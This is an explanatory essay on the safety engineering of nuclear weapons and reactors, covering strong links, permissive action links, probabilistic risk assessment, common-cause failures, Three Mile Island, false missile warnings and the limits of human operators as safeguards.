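Strong links don't help if a crash or a bullet sets off the conventional explosive directly. Walske's last requirement, one-point safety, covers this case by requiring that an explosion starting at a single point almost never cause a nuclear detonation. This is achievable because a nuclear detonation needs a very even implosion, and an explosion that starts at one point is lopsided. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) requires this property to come from the nuclear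 design itself, not from a separate safety device.

One-point safety does not prove that an accident cannot cause a nuclear explosion, though people who know a little about weapons often cite it as proof. *Accidents and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out this mistake. If a fire connects a battery to the firing circuit, the explosive goes off as its designers intended, and one-point safety offers no protection. At Goldsboro, the danger was a false firing signal. A weapon therefore needs both one-point safety and reliable isolation.

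A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium, as the bombs at Palomares did. Insensitive high explosive reduces this danger because it is very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire. The disadvantage is that it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer who wants the same energy needs

1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5

times as much of it. A heavier warhead shortens a missile's range or reduces the number of warheads it can carry.

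Insensitive explosive may still burn, and plutonium can burn with it. Fire-resistant cores enclose the plutonium in a heat-resistant shell meant to contain it in a jet-fuel fire. The shell cannot reliably survive burning rocket propellant, which may burn about 1,000°C hotter, and it will not contain the plutonium if the explosive detonates.

### Locks against unauthorized use

Protecting a weapon from fire is a different problem from stopping a person who intends to set it off. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) defines safety as preventing accidental detonations and radioactive releases, security as preventing unauthorized physical access, and control as preventing unauthorized use.

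The best-known control device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps people from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1961, as the United States was deploying more weapons abroad and preparing to train allied forces to use them, a Sandia report recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody be alone with a weapon. Submarine-launched missiles did not yet have such locks in 1995.

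Permissive action links and strong links are easy to confuse because both respond to a code. A permissive action link is a lock that must stop a person who can read a manual, so its code has to be secret. A strong link is a switch that must stop a current that happens to resemble a command, so it needs a pattern that is very unlikely to occur by chance. Neither device can replace the other, because fire could send current around a lock with a secret code, and a thief could have a copy of the strong link's pattern.

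Safety features and control features can also interfere with each other. An extra lock adds wiring and components inside a weapon, and these may behave unpredictably in an accident. The Department of Defense requires that control features not degrade safety, and that anyone making a decision about one consider its effect on the other.

### Why the improvements took decades

By 1973, Sandia had the technical means to make the stockpile safer. The government did not begin modifying existing weapons until 1984, and in 1990 only about half the stockpile had new safety features.

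The demand that a weapon always work when ordered was part of the reason. In the late 1950s the Army had objected to an additional safety switch on missile warheads because it might fail to close in wartime. To illustrate the size of the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each strong link, and each link has the same chance of failing to close when used properly.

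| Strong links | Accidental arming, given a crash | Failure when properly ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 330 |

Adding a second link makes accidental arming a thousand times less likely and roughly doubles the number of duds, from five to about ten in a stockpile of 5,000 weapons. On these figures the second link is worth adding, because planners can allow for five more duds but can't make up for an accidental detonation. The military's objection would be much stronger if new switches were unreliable, which the Army had some reason to fear before it had any experience with them.

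Institutions mattered at least as much as engineering. Wellerstein observes that the Sandia engineers who studied safety were remote from the Air Force officers who handled the weapons, and that the Air Force eventually stopped telling the engineers about every accident. Sandia staff were sometimes tactless. When they called devices that prevent accidental arming "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 Sandia's vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that the military should retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon. According to Stevens, the response was "mostly delaying actions".

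Officials also took comfort from the record. After a review in the 1970s could not establish how unsafe some weapons were, senior officials decided that further study and gradual replacement would do, since no accidental detonation had ever happened. The formula for testing shows how weak this reasoning was. The United States counts 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If no detonation in 32 accidents is the only evidence, then

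(1 − p)³² = 0.05

and p is about 0.09. The record can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about 1 in 11 per accident. Even that is generous, because many of the weapons had no core in place.

The last of the 32 accidents happened at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman in a missile silo dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person. Crews recovered the warhead intact, but this didn't show that every other type would survive such an explosion.

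#### The Drell panel

In May 1990, Department of Energy officials told a Senate committee that safety problems in several types of warhead could have scattered radioactive debris. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that the officials insisted all the weapons were now safe, but that testimony from the weapon laboratories' directors undercut this. One of the weapons was a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. By the end of the year, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had banned crews from loading it onto those bombers in peacetime.

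Congress also asked for an independent review. The panel, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, reported in December 1990. It praised the military's care in handling weapons but concluded that military performance had taken priority during the Cold War. The Pentagon's directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which meant that weapons had to be only as safe as those requirements allowed.

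The panel recommended installing the new electrical safety features in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. It also wanted "red teams" to challenge each design. These teams would include no one from the team that had developed the design, and would have direct access to the cabinet secretaries if a dispute could not be settled. In any dispute, the designers would have to prove that a weapon was safe, not just point to a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

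Much of the later improvement came from retiring and moving weapons instead of redesigning them. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a paper for a group critical of the weapon laboratories, reports that arms reductions removed many older types and that President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, which put their weapons in storage. Aircraft had been involved in about 84% of the serious accidents, so this removed the main source of danger. The Navy also stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached.

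Other recommendations had little effect. The Navy kept conventional explosive in its newest Trident warhead because a replacement would have cost more than $3 billion and officials saw little benefit. The Air Force concluded that adding fire-resistant cores to weapons that already had the other safety features would create more risk than it removed. Mello argues that building thousands of replacement parts would endanger workers and the public. This is a reasonable objection to rebuilding weapons that rarely leave their bunkers, but a government that put armed bombers back in the air would need the design features again. According to Wolfgang, all modern US weapons followed the three principles by 2012.

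### How reactor protection differs

In a weapon with two strong links, both must close before the weapon can detonate, just as both channels in a "both of two" reactor shutdown system must signal before the reactor shuts down. Reactor designers avoid this arrangement for emergency shutdown because one faulty channel could prevent it. Weapon designers accept it because a weapon that does nothing in peacetime is safe.

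Like a weapon's safety devices, falling control rods go to the safe position when power is lost. But a reactor has no equivalent of a weapon's weak link, a vital part whose destruction can make the weapon permanently harmless, because destroying part of a reactor would not stop the fuel from producing decay heat.

Reactor engineers put redundant pumps and cables in separate rooms so that one fire cannot reach them all, whereas weapon engineers deliberately expose strong and weak links to the same fire. The weapon's safety argument depends on which link fails first, and shared exposure makes that order more predictable. However, it also exposes both strong links to the same hazard.

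The NRC can force owners to change an existing reactor, but no outside regulator had that power over existing weapons. The military service that would use a weapon chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. The Drell panel saw this as a conflict of interest.

People may still have to do something risky to make a damaged weapon safe, as with a damaged reactor. In December 1964, a small rocket fired by mistake in a missile silo in South Dakota, and a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force was ready to move it without outside advice. Engineers from the laboratories feared that static electricity could set off a detonation and insisted on isolating the warhead from the crane, so the crew lifted it out in a nylon cargo net. Unlike reactor operators facing a loss of cooling, the crew had been able to wait a day for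 the engineers to arrive.

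## Calculating the risk and finding where the numbers fail

Designers of reactors and weapons rely on several protections not all failing at once. Accidents are usually too rare for them to measure how often that happens, but they have records of how often pumps, valves and switches fail. Probabilistic risk assessment combines such records with estimates of human error to calculate how often an accident can be expected.

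Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four steps. Analysts define the outcomes that matter, list the events that could start an accident, connect the two with diagrams called event trees and fault trees, and then put in the numbers. They can stop at core damage (Level 1) or continue to the release of radioactive material (Level 2) or harm to the public (Level 3).

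### A worked example

An event tree starts from one event and follows it forward, branching wherever a protection may work or fail. In an example with invented figures, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can keep the fuel covered for eight hours, until its batteries run down. If that pump fails too, workers have one hour to restore outside power.

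A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose a generator fails to start one time in 100, stops while running 6 times in 1,000, and overheats because a cooling valve sticks 4 times in 1,000. Any one of these causes is enough, so the analyst adds them:

1/100 + 6/1,000 + 4/1,000 = 1/50

(This slightly overstates the total, because two causes can occur at once.) The plant loses all diesel power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies:

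1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500

That result goes into the event tree. Suppose also that the steam-driven pump fails one time in 20, and that outside power stays off for more than one hour half the time and more than eight hours one time in ten. The tree then has five paths.

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Outside power | Result | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one runs | Not needed | Not needed | Fuel stays cool | 20 years |
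| Both fail | Works | Back within 8 hours | Fuel stays cool | 58,000 years |
| Both fail | Works | Still off after 8 hours | Core damage | 526,000 years |
| Both fail | Fails | Back within 1 hour | Fuel stays cool | 2 million years |
| Both fail | Fails | Still off after 1 hour | Core damage | 2 million years |

The third path, for example, comes from

1/20 × 1/2,500 × 19/20 × 1/10 ≈ 1/526,000

Adding the two paths that end in core damage gives

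1/526,000 + 1/2,000,000 ≈ 1/417,000

or one damaged core in about 417,000 years from this cause. A full assessment repeats the exercise for pipe breaks, fires, floods and other starting events, and adds up the results. In an example that Lochbaum calls fairly representative of US pressurized water reactors, loss of outside power contributes 39% of the core damage frequency.

Each probability has to reflect what has already happened on that path. A hurricane that brings down power lines also slows repair crews, so an average of all past repair times would be too short.

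### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two protections each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million. Now suppose that 1% of each one's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire or a mistake in a maintenance procedure. The probability that both fail becomes

1% × 1/1,000 + (99% × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/91,000

which is 11 times higher. The shared cause now accounts for about 91% of the double failures. Adding a third protection with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about 1 in 100,000. Halving the shared portion to 0.5% would do more, improving it to about 1 in 167,000.

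A difference of this size can decide whether a design meets the rules. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that Canada requires each safety system to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and failures to shut down the reactor to occur less than once in 100,000 demands. If two shutdown systems only just met the first limit and shared 1% of their failures, they would not meet the second.

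Shared causes matter most where the equipment is otherwise very reliable. If the two generators in the worked example shared 1% of their failures, the core damage frequency would rise only from 1 in 417,000 to about 1 in 280,000, because generators that each fail one time in 50 already fail together fairly often by chance. The shared portion is also hardest to measure in reliable equipment. If the two protections that each fail once in 1,000 demands shared 1% of their failures, engineers would see a shared failure only once in 100,000 demands, on average.

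The cable fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 was a shared cause of this kind. It disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), it burned for about seven and a half hours and also disabled many of Unit 2's systems. Nuclear Engineering International reports that control panel lights gave false indications.

The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure in Unit 1 so that a pump from the ordinary water supply could refill the reactor. *Fire When Not Ready*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, estimates that the water fell from its normal level of about 15 feet above the core to within 18 inches of it. Five and a half hours into the fire, the last working relief valves failed, and the operators could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump still supplying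 water was a small one meant for the control rod drives, but workers repaired the valves in time.

An event tree that gave each cooling system its own failure probability would have made this loss look almost impossible. It would also have left out the operators' improvisation with equipment not installed for emergencies, which saved the reactor.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Seven months after the fire, the NRC published the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The AEC had begun it in 1972 to advise Congress on a nuclear accident insurance law. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million, according to an NRC history. Some officials hoped it would prove that reactors were safe. The AEC's Stephen Hanauer was less sure. According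 to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The analysts built event and fault trees for two reactors and applied the results to a fleet of 100. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that few of those accidents would kill many people. According to the NRC's press release, a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident. That is 1/2,500 of the limit the NRC later derived from its safety goals.

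Fierce criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising, which overstated the risk, but it dealt poorly with shared failures, which understated it. Lewis and colleagues were certain, however, that the study's stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

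Their most striking example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion demands. If one failure in 100 affected all three, the answer would be once in a million. The study's analysts had no good way to choose, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root:

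√(1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/1,000,000,000

An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a range, because a single number hid how little anyone knew.

Lewis and colleagues also objected to the study's analysis of Browns Ferry, which gave such a fire a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. The analysts had treated the failure of the last relief valves as if it could have happened at any moment, with an average delay of five and a half hours. In fact, the valves had stopped because their shared air supply ran out after heavy use. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

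The industry did not accept all of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the margins of error were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. In January 1979 the NRC sided largely with the reviewers. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

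Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The study's ranking of dangers turned out to be more useful than its totals, because it had identified small leaks, minor disturbances and human error as important contributors to risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings.

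### Counting the meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. That is enough experience to check the calculated risks against, but the result depends on what one counts.

| What counts | Number | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 4,000 reactor-years |
| Separate accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 6,700 reactor-years |
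| The five reactors, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (US, 1966) and Saint-Laurent (France, 1969 and 1980) | 8 | 2,500 reactor-years |
| US accidents since 1979 | 1 | 5,000 US reactor-years |

Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, which is a reason to count Fukushima three times. But a statistical test requires independent events, and one flood caused all three meltdowns. Analysts usually calculate the risk for one reactor at a time, so they miss accidents that damage several at once. Gordon and colleagues list the combined risk of several reactors on one site among the problems regulators are still working on.

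Some people would leave out Chernobyl because most countries never built reactors of that type, which is reasonable when estimating the risk of an American plant. Excluding accidents this way is less reasonable as a general habit, since every accident has some special cause, and an analyst who removes each one afterwards will always be left with a record of no accidents.

At the Reactor Safety Study's rate, 20,000 reactor-years should have produced one core melt, or up to five within the stated margin of error. The real count is between the middle and the top of that range, or above the range if partial melts are included. The study was about American reactors, though. For 5,000 reactor-years, its rate implies a 22% chance of at least one core melt, so Three Mile Island alone does not refute it. But the accident makes it harder to believe that the study was 12 times too pessimistic, because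 the chance of any US core melt would then have been only a few per cent.

Today's estimates are lower. Johnson gives a typical figure of about 1 in 100,000 a year for US reactors. If that rate had applied to every reactor in the world since the start, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 1 in 900, so the past average was almost certainly higher. The current US figure could still be right, because owners changed their plants after each accident. If it is, today's American plants are about 15 times safer than the historical world average.

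### What a clean record proves

After n trials without a failure, the highest failure probability consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut for the weapon-testing formula the rule of three.

In 1978 the largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. The rule gives

3/300 = 1/100

so experience could rule out only a rate above 1 in 100 a year, which is 200 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. From the Fukushima accident to the end of 2024, the world's reactors ran for about 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. That rules out a rate above about 1 in 2,000. It would be a mistake to read either figure as an estimate of the risk, which could be far lower. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and reactors get older.

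The problem is extreme for software. Designers of some aircraft computers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To confirm that by testing, at 95% confidence, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 342 years. The test conditions would also have to resemble real flights, and engineers would have to restart the count each time they corrected a fault, because the corrected program would be a new one.

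The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that such reliability is beyond what anyone can establish before putting a system into use. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. On a standard assumption about what "no idea" means, the chance that it will survive another s hours is

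t / (t + s)

After a faultless year, the chance of a second faultless year is only one half. An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but those reasons would have to be nearly as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini considered careful development, mathematical proof and the use of several different programs, and found that none of them provided strong enough reasons. A fleet of airliners can eventually accumulate a billion hours of flight, but it has to carry passengers before that evidence exists.

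Their argument does not apply to modest reliability claims. A simulator can run the roughly 3,000 realistic tests needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, so designers can require that level of reliability from software and use other protections to reduce the risk further.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

A risk assessment gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the assessment is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility that it is not:

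P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

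A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. These figures don't cover reactor assessments, but risk analysts are unlikely to be thousands of times more careful.

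For reactors, the accident record suggests a value for the other uncertain number. Suppose a company calculates that its new design will suffer core damage once in 10 million years. Allow a 1% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and assume that the reactor would then do no better than the historical 1 in 4,000. The result is

99% × 1/10,000,000 + 1% × 1/4,000 ≈ 1/385,000

or 26 times the company's figure. Adding equipment that halved the calculated risk would improve this by only about 2%. An independent review that caught nine out of ten serious flaws would improve it to about 1 in 2.9 million. At very low calculated risks, checking the analysis can be worth much more than another pump.

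For ordinary risks, a flaw in the calculation could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and hardly any lower. A more serious problem with the formula is that people have to guess the chance of a flaw and the danger if there is one, so it can make almost any remote risk look serious. The formula gives a good reason to distrust a tiny number, but it is a poor way to calculate a better one.

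### Weapons

American weapon laboratories use the same methods to certify that warheads meet the Walske criteria. Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues describes how the laboratories combine tests and models of individual components. It also describes separate "inadvertent launch analyses", which use fault trees to examine human error and equipment failure across a whole weapon system. No public document explains what standard the launch analyses have to meet.

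Rowan's first concern is scenarios the analysts never thought of. In 2007, Air Force crews at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. The weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for for 36 hours. If the bomber had crashed, the emergency teams would not have known nuclear weapons were on board. An analyst who assumed that crews know which missiles are nuclear would not have drawn a branch for this flight.

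Correlated failures are harder to detect in a weapon than in a reactor, because a link between two safety devices may appear only under severe damage. According to a Department of Defense manual quoted by Rowan, combinations of abnormal conditions "may not have been tested extensively for their combined effects". Even a small correlation would undermine the laboratories' claim of 1 in a million for an accident, as it undermined the figure for the two protections that shared 1% of their failures.

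The figures for human error can be weaker still. Rowan cites a 1998 article by the safety specialist Niles Welch about a Navy procedure. The article puts an operator's chance of making a mistake at one step at 1 in a million, and the only evidence it offers is that the operator is well trained. By the rule of three, supporting that number would take about three million repetitions without a mistake. According to Rowan, the laboratories account for human error during manufacture, assembly and testing, but may not for weapons in the field.

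Ord and colleagues' example happens to start from 1 in a billion, which is also the Walske limit for a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. If 5,000 weapons all met that limit independently, the chance of an accidental detonation among them would be about 1 in 200,000. But one safety argument may cover many weapons, so a flaw in it could affect them all. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, each weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detonating. A detonation among the 5,000 would then be almost certain if the argument were wrong, so the overall chance would be about 1 in 1,000. These figures are guesses about a flaw that nobody has found, but they illustrate why a calculated risk of 1 in a billion guarantees little on its own.

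Probabilistic risk assessment is even weaker for deliberate attacks. Rowan reports that the US National Academies advised against relying on it to improve security at nuclear weapon sites, because nobody can quantify the possible attacks well.

### What the calculation is still good for

Many errors that make a total risk estimate wrong do not change how possible improvements compare. In the worked example, a steam-driven pump that never failed would reduce the core damage frequency by about 17%. Batteries that lasted long enough to halve the chance of running out before power returned would reduce it by about 40%. If the plant really lost outside power three times as often as the analyst assumed, both percentages would stay the same, and the batteries would still be the better purchase.

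The Reactor Safety Study soon proved useful in this way. It found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactors it examined. According to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had received attention at the affected reactors by 1978. In 1979 the NRC disowned the study's total but still let its staff use the estimates to compare designs, as long as they considered the reviewers' criticisms.

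NRC inspectors use risk calculations to decide what to inspect. In Lochbaum's representative plant, perfectly reliable diesel generators would reduce the core damage frequency by slightly more than 25%, while a perfectly reliable compressed-air system would reduce it by 2% or 3%, so inspectors spend far more time on the generators. The NRC also recalculates the risk after an equipment failure to judge how close a plant came to an accident.

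Comparisons can be wrong too. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, Devanney, a hostile critic, compares the NRC's and the plants' estimates of how much five serious faults had increased the risk. The estimates differed by more than a factor of ten in every case, and by a factor of 800 in one. Devanney concludes that both sets of numbers are meaningless. Five cases from the most serious categories are too few to show that, but they show that a plant's model can make a fault look minor when the regulator's does not.

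Regulators disagree about how much weight the totals deserve. Gordon and colleagues found that many countries set numerical limits or goals for core damage, often 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, while regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set none. The trees are useful under either approach, because engineers have to work out what each pump and valve depends on to draw one. But they don't help with dangers that nobody has included. If a model leaves out fires, for example, moving two cables further apart so that one fire is less likely to burn both doesn't reduce the calculated risk.

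## Relying on people to stop a catastrophe

When equipment fails in a way nobody analysed, the last protection is often a person. At Browns Ferry, operators saved a reactor by using a pump meant for another job. At Three Mile Island four years later, operators turned down the emergency pumps that would have saved the core. A designer who counts operators as a layer of protection therefore needs some way to tell these cases apart.

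Four conditions matter most:

- **Independent information.** The person can check a report of danger, or of safety, against something other than the equipment that produced it.
- **Enough time.** The person can finish the check and act before the harm happens.
- **Authority to refuse.** The person may stop the action without permission from whoever ordered it.
- **Training for the case.** The person has practised for this kind of failure, including cases in which the equipment is wrong.

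Someone who lacks one of these may still catch an error, but a designer can't count on it.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed about 10 seconds later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

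The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone off, but the light showed only that the power holding the valve open was off. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* adds that no instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the circuit. This usually worked, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. Water and steam flowed up towards the leak, so the tank looked full while the core was losing water.

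The emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

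Rough arithmetic supports this. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the circuit could hold:

32,000 / 100 = 320 gallons per minute

At full flow the pumps could have replaced that three times over. At the reduced flow, the circuit lost at least 220 gallons a minute. (The leak would have been somewhat faster at the higher pressure that full pumping would have kept up.)

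According to the NRC, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate as the pressure fell, and the operators switched them off. The fuel overheated soon afterwards. Someone closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the leak began, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

The operators could have solved the problem with one switch, and they had plenty of time to do it. They also had the authority to override safety systems, which did harm because it let them defeat those systems too. They had no reliable way to check the valve and the core, and their training had prepared them for the wrong danger. The unusually hot pipe beyond the valve was a clue, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks and they had got used to high readings.

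The operators at Three Mile Island did make an error, but that is a poor explanation of what happened in the control room, because they could have been better trained. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the flow of emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned in writing that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

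### Three false missile warnings

Officers who watch for missile attacks can receive convincing reports of an attack that is not happening. This happened twice in the United States and once in the Soviet Union within four years. Elise Rowan lists the two American false alarms among events that could have led to a launch by miscalculation.

| | November 1979 (US) | June 1980 (US) | September 1983 (USSR) |
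|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Training data entered the live warning system | A cheap computer chip failed and put wrong digits into messages | Sunlight on high clouds resembled missile exhaust to a satellite |
| Reported attack | A massive Soviet strike | Two missiles, then 200 or more | One missile, then four others |
| Time taken to reject it | About six minutes | Minutes | About five minutes |
| Evidence against it | Radars and satellites showed no missiles | Sensors showed nothing, and displays at different command posts disagreed | Too few missiles for a first strike, and no radar confirmation |

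The American officers could check the faulty displays against the radars and satellites, which were unaffected because the false data had entered downstream, in the computers and communications. Even so, fighters took off in 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. Six minutes is also a large part of the time available, since a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less.

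Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had less information. The alarm came from the satellites themselves, and ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon some minutes later. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system, so he reported a false alarm. He later said that he had been about 50 percent sure, and that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on.

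The journalist Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human to make the final decision on nuclear use presumably picture someone like Petrov. Petrov is a weak precedent because he met the condition of independent information only through his own reasoning, and because an attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts would have set off much the same alarm.

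Some invented figures show why independent sensors matter so much. Suppose serious false alarms happen once a year and surprise attacks once in 1,000 years. Any given alarm is then about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real, and an officer can dismiss it with some confidence. Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack this month to 1 in 10, while the chance of a false alarm this month is still 1 in 12. The odds that an alarm is real are

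1/10 ÷ 1/12 = 1.2 to 1

or about 55%. If a separate radar that would detect 19 out of 20 attacks shows nothing, the odds drop to

1.2 × 1/20 = 0.06 to 1

or about 6%. The officer's common sense is enough in quiet times but fails in a crisis, when the second sensor does nearly all the work. In September 1983 relations were already bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm.

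### Two people and one false order

The best-known human safeguard on nuclear weapons is the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre must also send the command.

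The US military also screens the people assigned to nuclear duties. Its Personnel Reliability Program checks their backgrounds, medical and psychological fitness, and alcohol and drug use, and supervisors continue to watch for problems. In the 1970s and 1980s, the program removed several thousand people a year from these duties. Screening is still imperfect, and Rowan cites a guide to insider threats that lists the belief that background checks are foolproof as a dangerous assumption.

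Together these measures work well against a rogue officer. If one in 1,000 officers who passed screening were willing to launch without orders, both officers would be willing in only about one pair in a million, as long as neither had recruited the other.

Multiplying the two officers' individual probabilities of failure doesn't work when a false warning has led the President to give the order. The order is authentic, so both officers will confirm it when they check the same message against the same codes. The false warning is a common-cause failure for everyone below the President. Loyal and stable officers will carry out the order whether there are one, two or a hundred of them.

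In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. That was harsh, but his superiors faced a real problem. Launch crews have no radar data of their own, and if each crew judged the President's reasons for itself, an enemy could hope that enough of them would refuse. People who can see the evidence have to check whether an attack is real before an order reaches the crews.

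### Aircraft taken for attackers

Air defence crews make similar decisions with conventional weapons. They make them more often, and some have gone wrong.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy Hornet on April 2, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the Hornet as a ballistic missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery that fired at it had no link to the wider air defence network, and its crew had about a minute to decide.

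These crews had the authority to hold fire, but little independent information and almost no time. Their training also taught them to trust the system. A Defense Science Board task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and only nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile attack. Even a very low rate of misclassification was therefore likely to put a friendly aircraft in danger. Training crews to trust the system might suit a war with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft.

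Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students on a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem that other instruments showed, those students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The experiment tested students rather than Patriot crews, but the effect was large.

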